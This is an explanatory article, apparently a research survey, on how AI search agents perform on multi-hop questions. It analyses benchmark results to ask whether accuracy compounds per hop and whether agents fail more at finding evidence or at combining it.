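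One German question can be answered with only a video, a map and a report, but it starts from a passing remark that a text search is unlikely to find. In a YouTube video about an update to the driving game Euro Truck Simulator 2, the presenter says the developers put a 30 speed-limit sign on the right pole but forgot to make the sidewalk cobblestone. The agent has to find that moment, work out which real street it shows, and use a map to identify the bank a few meters back. It then has to find out which of the bank's continuing businesses had the second-highest operating profit in its 2010 remuneration report. The answer is Wealth Management & Swiss Bank.

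GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, but with its built-in search it reached 19.15% on HyperBrowseComp. The media and languages don't explain the whole difference. Models can answer many BrowseComp questions from memory, whereas Aji and colleagues tested 500 candidate questions on seven models without internet access and removed 77 that the models could answer or guess. They also limited agents to 25 research steps, while OpenAI's 90.4% is the best score at any level of effort.

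The search tool also changed the results. The researchers ran three models both with their built-in search and with Exa, an outside search service.

| Model | Built-in search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.68% | 22.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.53% | 18.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.15% | 26.71% |

With built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best score of any system in the study and GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind. With Exa, their order reversed. All three models used far more text with Exa, so extra reading alone can't explain why only GPT-5.6 Sol improved. Aji and colleagues suggest that Google's models are closely adapted to Google's own search and YouTube, which is plausible given how many questions involve video. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) recommends comparing models by giving every agent the same fixed retrieval system, because live search services are opaque and can differ between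 studies. However, a fixed system can't show how well a company's model works with its own search engine, which is the combination its customers use.

With built-in search, all five models tested failed on the same 244 of the 423 questions. These shared failures were most common when the evidence was a graph, plot or image. Among languages, they were most common in German and Indonesian, but this is weak evidence of how well the models handle either language, because each language has its own questions and some sets may be harder. To isolate the effect of language, a benchmark would need to change only the language. A cross-lingual version of BrowseComp-Plus comes close by translating the documents and leaving the questions in English.

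The questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for agents, even when both follow the same chain of clues. In a small test, native speakers attempted 30 of the questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They worked without help from language models and could give up after an hour. They solved 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, but only eight questions were in both sets. On the Indonesian questions, people solved six of ten and the model solved three. On the Vietnamese ones, people solved six and the model solved seven.

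### Choosing the right kind of evidence

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MERRIN*, examined whether agents recognize when text isn't enough. All 162 of their questions require evidence other than plain text, but none includes an instruction to look at an image or watch a video. To check that text wasn't enough, reviewers split each question into smaller ones and tried to answer those through text searches, first without the answer and then with it. They kept a question only if there was at least one part they couldn't answer either time.

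A question about the first equation in a recorded lecture takes only one hop, but an agent can still get it wrong. It may rely on a written summary that omits the equation, open a shortened version of the video, or find the right recording but read off the third equation instead of the first.

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools for images, video and audio, answered 40.1% of the questions. Across the six models tested in every setting, average accuracy was 17.3% without search, 23.1% with built-in search and 33.7% with the additional tools. Built-in search often couldn't process video or audio, so part of the improvement came from giving the models access to the evidence.

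Access to other media didn't solve the problem, because agents kept choosing text. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence that the best agent retrieved, but only 31.4% of the gold evidence. Images made up 6.8% of what the agent retrieved, and video or audio made up 5.5%. More searching didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.4 mini made about 39 searches per question with its built-in search and scored 15.6%, but made only nine with the additional tools and scored 31.1%.

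When Wang and colleagues gave the best agent the gold evidence directly, its accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 47.7%. They conclude that reasoning is a bigger obstacle than search. But "reasoning" in this test includes perception, such as counting objects in a video or reading a value from a chart, so the result may not apply to multi-hop questions whose evidence is all text. People scored 71.4% on a sample of 50 questions, with about a third as many searches as the agents. Their mistakes were often of the same kind, such as miscounting or missing a detail after finding the right source.

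## How much does accuracy fall as hops are added?

The calculation that MuSiQue's makers began with also gives a first estimate here. If an agent gets each of *n* hops right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, then:

P(right answer) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

At *p* = 0.9, the agent answers 81% of two-hop questions and 59% of five-hop questions. Its success rate halves every 6.6 hops, compared with about every two hops at *p* = 0.7 and every 69 at *p* = 0.99. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same result in terms of the failure rate per step, ε, and adds the upper limit (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ e<sup>−ε*N*</sup> for *N* steps. With a 5% failure rate per step, an agent would complete ten steps 59.9% of the time, just under the limit of 60.7%.

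The hops of a sequential question clearly do affect one another, because each search uses the answer to the one before. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system for answering multi-hop questions, therefore starts from the chain rule of probability. If *R*<sub>i</sub> means that the system finds the right passage at hop *i*, the probability of completing *k* hops is

P(*R*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*R*<sub>2</sub> | *R*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*R*<sub>k</sub> | *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>k−1</sub>)

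This product reduces to *r*<sup>*k*</sup> if every factor equals *r*. The formula therefore requires only a constant chance of success at each hop, given that the earlier hops succeeded, rather than full independence. It also assumes that the agent can't reach the right answer after a mistake by luck, by a shortcut or by correcting itself.

### A test on 1,305 questions

*AgenticRAGTracer*, the benchmark by You and colleagues that includes the Amherst and star questions, can be used to test the formula because it labels questions by both length and type. GPT-4o-mini wrote single-hop questions from Wikipedia articles chosen at random from those that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue had not used. The researchers then combined these into two-hop questions and lengthened some of them one step at a time. Three people reviewed every question.

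All 13 models ran in the same ReAct loop with the same search tool. Every model's exact-match score fell with each added hop, on both sequential and comparison questions. The table shows GPT-5's scores, with predictions in brackets. For each prediction, *p* is the square root of the two-hop score, which is about 0.70 for sequential questions scored by exact match.

| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
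|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, exact match | 48.4% | 33.3% (33.7%) | 22.6% (23.4%) |
| Sequential, model grader | 70.0% | 42.3% (58.6%) | 39.3% (49.0%) |
| Comparison, exact match | 76.2% | 69.8% (66.5%) | 26.6% (58.1%) |
| Comparison, model grader | 88.1% | 81.3% (82.7%) | 45.3% (77.6%) |

The first row fits the formula almost perfectly. The other models' sequential scores fit less closely, but all 26 predictions for the 13 models are within nine points of the actual exact-match score. An error of that size can be large relative to a weak model's score. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 11.7% at three hops, where the formula predicts 20.4%.

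One reason not to read much into GPT-5's close fit is the small number of questions. The reported percentages imply 393 sequential questions with two hops, 111 with three and 84 with four. Chance alone makes the three-hop and four-hop scores uncertain by about nine points in either direction, so a straight line from 48.4% to 22.6% would fit them about as well as the formula does.

The other is the scoring rule. If exact match rejected many correct answers because of their wording, as the model grader's 70.0% suggests, the square root of 48.4% isn't the chance of completing a hop. The model grader's scores don't follow the formula. They drop 28 points from two hops to three, then only 3 points from three hops to four. You et al. compared this grader with people and with two stronger models on 20 answers from each subset and found nearly perfect agreement, so its scores are probably more accurate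 than exact match. The close match in the first row is therefore at least partly a coincidence.

### Why the comparison questions don't fit

GPT-5 kept 92% of its two-hop comparison score when the questions gained a third hop, but only 38% of its three-hop score when they gained a fourth. The percentages imply 471, 182 and 64 comparison questions at two, three and four hops. With 64 questions, the four-hop score is uncertain by about 11 points, but the prediction misses it by 31. Each of the 13 models lost between 47% and 79% of its exact-match score from three hops to four, which suggests that something about the questions caused the drop.

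The star example suggests a reason. The agent may not need a new search for the third hop, to the spacecraft that measured the hotter star's parallax, because that fact is in an article it already needed for the comparison. The fourth hop, to the size of the spacecraft's catalogue, requires a different article. In the Amherst chain, by contrast, every hop leads to a new article. If many comparison questions resemble the star example, their third hop adds almost no work, and their fourth is the first that requires the agent to follow a link.

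The two-hop comparison scores also overstate the agent's ability. An agent that finds neither temperature can still pick the hotter star half the time, and exact match is easier to satisfy because the answer is a name copied from the question. The four-hop answer is "118,218 entries", so a reply of "118,218" would fail exact match. Wording can't explain most of the drop, though, since the model grader's score also fell from 81.3% to 45.3%.

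For each long question, You et al. recorded the number of hops in the longest version that a model could answer, including the shorter questions they had built it from. GPT-5 averaged 3.20 hops on four-hop comparison questions and 2.40 on four-hop sequential ones. Excluding the questions it answered in full lowers these averages to between 2.5 and 2.9 for comparison questions and between 1.4 and 1.9 for sequential ones, depending on the scoring rule. When GPT-5 failed, it tended to fail near the end of comparison questions and near the beginning of sequential ones, so a single value of *p* for every hop can't describe both types.

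### Right answers take about as many steps as there are hops

On four-hop questions of both types, all 13 models averaged between 3.8 and 5.0 steps when they answered correctly. Wrong answers varied much more. On sequential questions, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 and 2.8. GPT-5's failures were mostly long searches, and DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop too soon. (The three-hop step counts are almost identical for the two question types, which may be a copying error, so the four-hop figures are safer to use.)

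You et al. conclude that success depends on matching the number of steps to the question, but the data don't show that the number of steps causes success. An agent that can't find a page keeps searching, so a long run may be a symptom of a hard question. The instructions also encouraged the match by telling the agent to write a plan and then carry out one search at a time.

The number of documents retrieved per search, which each model chose, may also matter. GPT-4o requested far fewer than GPT-5 or Grok-4, and You and colleagues attribute its low score of 24.9% on two-hop sequential questions to this. If they are right, *p* partly reflects how an agent uses its search tool, and a different setting could change it.

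### Chains of tool calls

The formula can also start from a measured single-hop score. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions they answer by calling database tools. Some questions need one call, and others need a chain of calls in which the result of one supplies the input for the next. The agents weren't told how many calls a question needed. In the table, each model's predicted score on the chains, which average 2.04 calls, is the square of its single-call score.

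| Model | One call | Predicted for two calls | Actual score on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| Granite-4h-small | 50.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 22.6% | 32.7% |

The prediction is within three points for the first three models and at least ten points too low for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Granite did about equally well on single calls, but Sonnet did much better on chains, so a single-hop score isn't enough to predict a multi-hop one.

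The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions. Naik and colleagues built the chains from questions they could link together and put the ones they couldn't link in the single-call set. The chains may also contain more faulty questions. In a sample of 60, human reviewers rated 87% as high quality.

Naik and colleagues report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer, but this finding is based on few long chains. The 869 chained questions have two to five hops and average 2.04 calls, so if each hop takes one call, fewer than 40 of them have more than two hops. The fall from one call to two is better supported, and it was smaller. Among the models in the table, it ranged from 23% of the single-call score for Sonnet to 48% for Granite.

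### The same questions with the evidence buried

Another test kept the questions the same but varied how hard the evidence was to find. In September 2026, Sánchez ran six models three times each on the 41 data-room questions described earlier. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it held the full set, most of which was irrelevant to any given question. The table averages the scores of the six models, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The last two columns give the value of *p* that would produce each score.

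| Declared hops | Questions | Clean | Buried | Implied *p*, clean | Implied *p*, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97.2% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9 | 92.5% | 79.7% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 17 | 84.5% | 70.5% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 7 | 66.3% | 57.2% | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The implied *p* falls steadily in both conditions as hops are added, whereas it would stay the same if all hops were equally hard. Extrapolating from the two-hop scores gives at least 93% at five hops, but the models scored 66% and 57%. Either the questions with longer chains also have harder steps, or the length of a chain makes each step harder.

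Burying the evidence lowered accuracy by about 13 points at three hops and 14 at four. The models did worse on three-hop questions with buried evidence than on four-hop questions in the clean condition. At two and four hops, however, adding a hop in the clean condition lowered accuracy more than burying the evidence did.

Individual models' results are less regular. When the evidence was buried, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 57.1% to 38.1% on five-hop questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 66.7%, and Fable 5 rose from 66.7% to 71.4%, a gain of one correct run out of 21. Search limits also affected the scores with buried evidence, since Fable 5 reached its limit on 55% of its runs and had to answer without searching further.

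Only seven questions have five declared hops, and running each of them three times doesn't make the sample larger. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants would change 46 marks, about 3% of all runs, across ten questions. The decline could be less steep if most of those questions have long chains.

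### Tests where longer chains weren't clearly harder

Tang and colleagues argue in *SciExplore* (July 2026) that a task's hop count doesn't track its difficulty for agents. Their evidence comes from 39 tasks that require moving between records in scientific databases. The scores below are for three systems that could search and for human testers.

| Hops | Tasks | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini 3 Pro with search | People |
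|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Tongyi DeepResearch did best on five-hop tasks, while people did worse with each added hop. The human scores follow the formula fairly well. People's two-hop score implies *p* = 0.82, and the formula then predicts 54%, 44%, 36% and 30% for the longer tasks.

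Tang and colleagues explain the difference by guess-and-verify. Extra hops reduce accuracy little if the agent can guess an item near the end of the chain. One question gives the formulas of two compounds, describes the reaction that produces one of them, and asks for the length of the mouse protein that catalyzes the reaction. The model recognized the reaction, named the enzyme deoxycytidine kinase from memory, and looked up the mouse version. It answered 260 amino acids without tracing the compounds through the databases.

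This account is plausible, but 39 tasks are too few to show that the number of hops doesn't matter. A single six-hop task changes a system's score on six-hop tasks by 25 points. Together, the six systems that could search were right in 36 of 114 attempts (32%) at two or three hops and 23 of 120 (19%) at four to six. That looks like a decline, though an uneven one, and the combined figures still come from the same 39 tasks.

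The selection of tasks may also have hidden an effect of hop count on accuracy. Tang and colleagues kept a task only if human checkers with a search engine couldn't solve it within ten minutes. A two-hop task that passes this filter probably involves an obscure record or an ambiguous description. The filter would therefore remove easy tasks with few hops and leave ones closer in difficulty to tasks with many hops.

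In another exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6% on the one-hop questions and 92.6% on the two-hop questions of a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's audit. The other five models scored 100% at one hop and between 91.2% and 95.6% at two. The quiz has only 34 one-hop questions, and Sánchez doesn't explain Gemini's result, but the 25-point gap shows that something else can affect a score more than the number of hops does.

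### Is depth itself difficult?

In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) accept the formula but argue that ambiguity causes the errors within single steps, and that a longer chain mainly amplifies them. If ambiguity reduces per-step accuracy *p* to 90%, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time and a ten-step chain 35%.

Their example of an easy chain is to find the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Each link leads to one person or very few, so the agent only has to follow the links in order. A request for a paper that cites one work and disagrees with another has fewer steps but may have thousands of candidates.

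Wu and colleagues built tasks of the second kind. In one type, the agent must list the items from a source, such as a set of code repositories, and find the one with a detail that produces a given MD5 hash. A hash is a string calculated from text, and it can't be used to search for that text, so the agent has to check the candidates one by one. GPT-5 solved 32.7% of these tasks in at least one of four attempts, which shows that a question can be hard without a long chain.

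Depth still matters. In the ten-step example, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% would increase success from 35% to 60%, and halving the number of steps would increase it to 59%. Whether to attribute failures to the steps or the ambiguity depends mostly on which of them one can change. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary depth while holding ambiguity constant.

An older experiment suggests that adding steps makes each step harder, contrary to another assumption in their argument. *MMInA* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on tasks that span several websites, such as booking a flight and then finding a guide and a hotel, where each hop was a subtask on one site. If only the difficulty of the step mattered, an agent would complete the first hop equally often however many hops followed. The first hops were similar in kind, but GPT-4V completed them in 56.5% of two-hop tasks,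 22.7% of three-hop tasks and 12.3% of five-hop tasks.

The agents generally did well on the same subtasks when given them separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger search space and to weak handling of long inputs. The instructions for a longer task listed more websites, and an agent that got stuck on one often switched to another. GPT-4V is far weaker than current models, and booking a trip differs from answering a question, so the effect may be a different size for current models answering questions. But the result shows how a longer request can lower *p* from the first step.

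### How to isolate the effect of hops

Longer chains usually come with longer questions, more obscure pages and more chances for ambiguity. To separate these effects from the effect of adding hops, a benchmark could ask for the same final fact at every length. With the Amherst chain, the one-hop version would ask where Jacobus Arminius gave his sermons on the Epistle to the Romans. The two-hop version would replace his name with "the Dutch Reformed theologian whose ideas Arminianism is based on", and the three-hop and four-hop versions would start from the Wesleyan church and Amherst, respectively. The answer is always Amsterdam, so the last page and the grading stay the same. *AgenticRAGTracer* instead adds hops at the end of the chain, which changes the answer each time.

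The other factors need their own controls:

- **Question length:** add true but unhelpful details to the shorter versions until all have about the same number of words.
- **Obscurity:** test each step as a separate question, and give short and long chains steps with similar scores.
- **Ambiguity:** write two versions of each description, one that fits a single candidate and one that fits several until the agent checks a further detail, and use both at every length.

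*AgentHop* (2026) uses a small design of this type. It tests two depths, each with questions that ask for one research paper and questions that ask for several. GPT-5.3 Codex's scores stayed within 17 points of each other across the four combinations, while DeepSeek-chat did very badly on deeper questions that asked for several papers. Averaging scores by depth alone would hide that pattern.

With such a set, researchers could measure how often an agent completes each step when given the correct answer to the previous one. They could then multiply those rates and compare the product with the agent's score on the whole chain. *Omanic* makes a related comparison by measuring errors on four steps both separately and within the chain. If the product matched the score, Wu and colleagues would be right that depth only amplifies errors within steps. A lower score on the whole chain would mean that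 chaining adds a difficulty of its own, and a higher one would suggest that the agent takes shortcuts or recovers from mistakes.

The test would need more long questions than any of these benchmarks has. The formula predicts that GPT-5's true accuracy is 34% at three hops and 23% at four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 300 separate questions at each length. They would need fewer if they used versions of the same question at every length, because they could then compare results within each chain.

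## Do agents fail at finding the evidence or at combining it?

An agent can fail a multi-hop question because it never opens the right source, or because it opens the source and still answers wrongly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often each happens, and their results differ on which is the bigger problem. On one benchmark, some of the strongest models lose more accuracy by never opening the evidence than by answering wrongly after opening it. In three other studies, most wrong answers came from models that had the evidence they needed, by each study's own measure. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines having the evidence and from how capable the answering model was.

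### Recall, conversion and a third term

Evidence recall, *R*, is the share of questions on which the agent opened all the gold evidence. The conversion rate, *V*, is the share of those questions that it answered correctly. Multiplying the two doesn't give the agent's accuracy, because an agent can also be right without all the gold evidence. If *U* is its accuracy on the remaining questions, then:

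accuracy = *R* × *V* + (1 − *R*) × *U*

Gemini-3 Pro's results on AgentHop show how much the third term can matter. The model opened all the gold papers for 826 of 1,011 questions (*R* = 81.7%) and answered about 795 of those correctly (*V* = 96.2%). The product of *R* and *V* is 78.6%, but the model's accuracy was 89.1% because it also correctly answered about 106 of the 185 questions for which it had not opened all the gold papers (*U* = 57%).

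The formula also shows which stage limits a model. Perfect recall would add (1 − *R*)(*V* − *U*) to its accuracy, and perfect conversion would add *R*(1 − *V*). For Gemini-3 Pro, perfect recall would add about 7 points and perfect conversion about 3. The 7-point estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that the model would do as well with the papers it missed as with those it found.

### How AgentHop works

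AgentHop, released in September 2026, has 1,011 four-option questions about computer-science papers. The agent receives the identifier of one "seed" paper and has to follow citations to the target papers, which contain the answer. There is one target paper for 568 of the questions and two for the other 443. The seed cites some targets directly, but the agent can reach others only through a bridge paper. On average, 311 papers lie within two citations of the seed.

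The agent has seven tools, which let it search by keyword, look up a paper's details, list its references, list its sections, read a section, write a note to itself and submit an answer. It may use at most 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points. Reading a section uses five points and each of the other look-ups uses one, so an agent that has done even one of those can read at most five sections. A run that exceeds a limit before submitting an answer counts as wrong.

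GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and the wrong options. One wrong option comes from answering with the seed paper alone, one from a nearby paper that isn't a target, and one from GPT-5.4's memory. An agent that stops too early will therefore usually find an option that fits what it has read. Three models helped remove questions that could be answered from the seed paper, and seven graduate students on the research team then checked the rest, one student per question. GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% on its own questions and 79.1% on 91 that a different model wrote, so writing the questions gave it no obvious advantage, though 91 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

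### One target paper or two

The benchmark's makers tested 19 models, all from early 2026 or before. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Recall, one target | Recall, two targets | Conversion, one target | Conversion, two targets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 86.8% | 75.2% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 81.2% | 62.3% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
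| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 60.0% | 93.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.1% | 52.1% | 78.8% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.4% | 56.9% | 61.3% | 50.4% | 44.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 66.7% | 55.3% | 63.6% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

All 19 models had lower recall with two targets, as expected when both papers are required. An agent with an 86.8% chance of finding each paper would find both 75.3% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemini-3 Pro's result. The same calculation gives 65.9% for GPT-5.3 codex, compared with its actual result of 62.3%. This calculation is only a rough guide because most one-target questions go through a bridge paper and most two-target questions don't.

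Conversion fell much less. It barely changed for Gemini-3 Pro, GPT-5.3 codex or Claude Opus 4.6, so once these models had opened both papers, combining them added little difficulty. It fell by 11 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 17 points for MiniMax-M2.7.

Each model's conversion rate covers a different set of questions because each model opened different papers, so *AgentHop* also compares pairs of models on only the questions where both had full recall. Gemini-3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had full recall on 226 two-target questions. Gemini alone was right on 20 of them and Sonnet alone on three, which is strong evidence of a real difference. This comparison could not reliably rank the four models just below Gemini.

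Applying the formula to the published figures shows how much each model would gain if one stage were perfect and nothing else changed.

| Model | Accuracy without all the gold papers | Gain from perfect recall | Gain from perfect conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 57% | 7 points | 3 points |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 63% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 9 points | 11 points |
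| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% | 17 points | 11 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16% | 13 points | 29 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16% | 16 points | 27 points |

Failure to find evidence limits Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4-31B, while Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 would gain far more from making better use of what they had already opened. Claude Opus and Sonnet are within a point of each other in accuracy, but Opus finds more evidence and Sonnet makes better use of what it finds. A developer who plans to supply the documents might therefore prefer Sonnet, even though Opus scores slightly higher overall.

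Gemma-4-31B's profile is less certain because its overall conversion rate varied between runs. The rate was 79.5% in the first run, which the table uses, and 72.2% and 68.5% in the other two. GPT-5.3 codex's rate was the same in all three of its runs.

A model's accuracy can also improve while its recall gets worse. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 38.1%, about six points more than its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On two-target questions, the newer model had a higher conversion rate (65.7% versus 45.0%) but lower recall (30.2% versus 47.2%).

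### What the split gets wrong

*AgentHop*'s conversion rate falls when a run opens every gold paper and then runs out of tokens, so a low rate doesn't always mean poor reasoning. Gemini-3 Flash submitted no answer in about 30% of its runs. That is more runs than failed without opening every gold paper, so at least about 80 of the unfinished runs must have opened them all. Gemini-3 Flash's conversion rate of 62.5% on one-target questions therefore partly reflects poor budgeting.

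Recall can also overstate how much evidence an agent found, because the benchmark counts a paper as found if the agent reads any section of it, even one without the relevant facts. In 14.3% of the runs with full recall, the agent had not read any passage labeled as direct evidence. Agents answered correctly in 49.3% of these runs, compared with 74% to 78% of the others. Some failures that look like poor synthesis are therefore failures to find the right section.

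Memory and guessing affect both sides of the split. In a closed-book test, the 19 models scored between 7.8% (Gemma-3-27B) and 73.4% (Gemini-3 Pro). The range of 18% to 49% given earlier covers only three of these models. Ten models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. *AgentHop* attributes the below-chance scores to the wrong options, one of which GPT-5.4 wrote to sound right to someone who hasn't read the papers.

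Gemini-3 Pro scored high closed-book, so the papers it opened may have contributed little to some of its "conversions". GPT-5.3 codex scored only 48.6% closed-book but 63% on questions where it had not opened all the gold papers. Partial evidence probably helped, for example by letting it rule out an option.

Three models scored lower with tools than without. One of these models, Gemini-3 Flash, dropped from 57.3% to 54.7%, mainly because many of its runs ended without an answer.

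### When agents stop searching

The models differ most visibly in what they do after opening a gold paper, and models from the same company tend to behave alike. OpenAI's models answer early. GPT-5.3 codex submitted its answer immediately after 47% of successful one-target searches and 66% of successful two-target ones. This saves effort but can end the search too soon. In 53% of the two-target runs where GPT-5.4 missed a paper, it had found the other one and then stopped searching and reading.

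The Claude models usually wrote a note before answering and almost never answered at once. DeepSeek-chat kept reading after 93% of successful one-target searches, and Gemini-3 Flash after 89%. Gemini-3 Pro kept reading after 49% and answered at once after 36%. Reading on isn't necessarily wasteful, since the agent gets no signal that it has reached a gold paper. Each model was also run as its company serves it, so these habits may partly reflect the company's settings.

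After reading a wrong paper, no model read a gold paper as its very next action more than 7.3% of the time. This figure understates how often agents recover, because an agent usually has to check a list of references or sections before it can read another paper. Gemini-3 Pro and the two OpenAI models went back to searching or browsing in about half of the cases where they had read a wrong paper, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note in 82% of them. Two of the three weakest models submitted an answer in more than 60%.

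### WebDetective: having the facts and still being wrong

*Demystifying Deep Search* attributes more of the agents' failures to combining evidence than to finding it. It tested 25 models from 2025 on WebDetective's 200 hint-free questions. The agents searched the masked copy of Wikipedia with up to 40 tool calls and a context of 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3-Pro scored highest, at 56.0%.

To decide whether an agent had the knowledge it needed, the researchers first checked which gold facts it had found by searching. They then asked the model about each missing fact separately, with prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". A question counts as "knowledge sufficient" if the model had found or could recall every gold fact, or if the pages the agent visited support the answer in another way.

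GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 158 of the 200 questions (79%) but answered only 50.5% of all questions correctly. The published scores imply that it was right on 88 of the 158 and on 13 of the other 42, so about 70 of its 99 failures were on questions for which it had sufficient knowledge. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had sufficient knowledge for 72.5% of the questions but answered only 21.5% correctly. Grok-4 had sufficient knowledge for 74.0% and answered 50.5% correctly.

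To find the cause of these failures, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave the model only the gold pages it had visited, without the rest of its search history. If the model still fails, they call the failure "forgetting", because the model could supply each missing fact when asked separately. If it now succeeds, they say the model was "led astray" in the original attempt, because the rest of the search history must have interfered.

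Averaged over all the models, forgetting was about ten percentage points more common than being led astray, and *Demystifying Deep Search* concludes that models mainly fail to use what they know. But this gap comes mainly from weaker models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which had a forgetting rate of 100%. For GPT-5, the published rates correspond to 28 cases of forgetting and 52 of being led astray, out of 158 questions. (The paper defines both rates as shares of failures, but its numbers fit shares of all 158 questions.) Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-Pro were also led astray more often than they forgot. Clutter therefore seems to have been the larger problem for the strongest models of 2025.

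WebDetective's "sufficient knowledge" label is also broad, since it includes models that can state two facts separately but, as the closed-book experiments showed, can still fail to combine them from memory. AgentHop instead requires the agent to open the sources.

### Evidence lost between the search and the answer

In some systems, the model that answers doesn't see everything the agent found. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DetouR*, studied four search agents whose results go to a separate model, the reader, which sees only ten passages. Evidence can then go missing at two points before the reader starts:

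P(reader has all the evidence) = P(agent finds it all) × P(selection keeps it all | agent finds it all)

More searching can reduce the second factor. A common way to merge search results ranks a passage higher if it appears in several searches. Roughly a quarter of the agents' follow-up searches nearly repeated an earlier one, so passages that kept reappearing displaced gold passages that had appeared only once. For one agent on 2WikiMultihopQA, the share of questions with complete evidence peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 10.9 points.

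The agents also overlooked pages that their search results linked to. One question asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The first search returned the page on Nancy Lincoln, which links to her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent looked into a man named Joseph Hanks instead. On HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of the gold pages that an agent never retrieved were linked from a top-three result of one of its searches.

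Chen and colleagues built DetouR, an add-on that addresses both problems without extra searches. When a query nearly repeats an earlier one, DetouR replaces it with a search for a page linked from the results so far. It then uses the links between passages to choose which ten to give the reader model. Average exact match rose from 31.6% to 35.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 40.6% to 42.0% on HotpotQA. Redirecting searches alone added only 0.8 and 0.3 points, partly because the original selection method discarded many of the newly found pages.

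They also sorted the wrong answers by cause for the agent with the new selection method but without redirected searches. The reader had all the gold pages for 55% of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57% on HotpotQA. In almost all the other cases, the agent's searches had missed at least one gold page. The selection step dropped a gold page in only 1% to 2% of cases.

These percentages reflect the reader at least as much as they reflect multi-hop questions. The reader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and even when given only the gold pages, it reached an exact match of just 48.8% and 57.3%. Exact match also counts some correct answers as reading errors. With a stronger reader and a more lenient grader, failed searches would probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

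### Evidence in view that the model overlooks

A model can have a document in its context and still fail to identify it as relevant. This failure is hard to classify as one of finding or combining, because it occurs after the search has succeeded but before the model combines anything. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) isolated the problem with a test that involves no searching. They gave 18 documents to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and varied the positions of the two documents that contained the evidence needed to answer the question.

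Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of two-hop MuSiQue questions correctly when both documents needed for the answer were among the first six, and 18.7% when both were among the middle six. With one document in each group, it scored 21.5%, which is below the 24.2% average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, meaning that the less visible document largely determines the result. The distance between the two documents within a group of six made little difference.

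Next, they added an instruction that named the two documents containing the answer. When those documents were among the last six, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. They conclude that most of the loss comes from failing to recognize the evidence. They acknowledge that this is an upper estimate, because the hint also reduces the number of documents the model has to consider from 18 to two.

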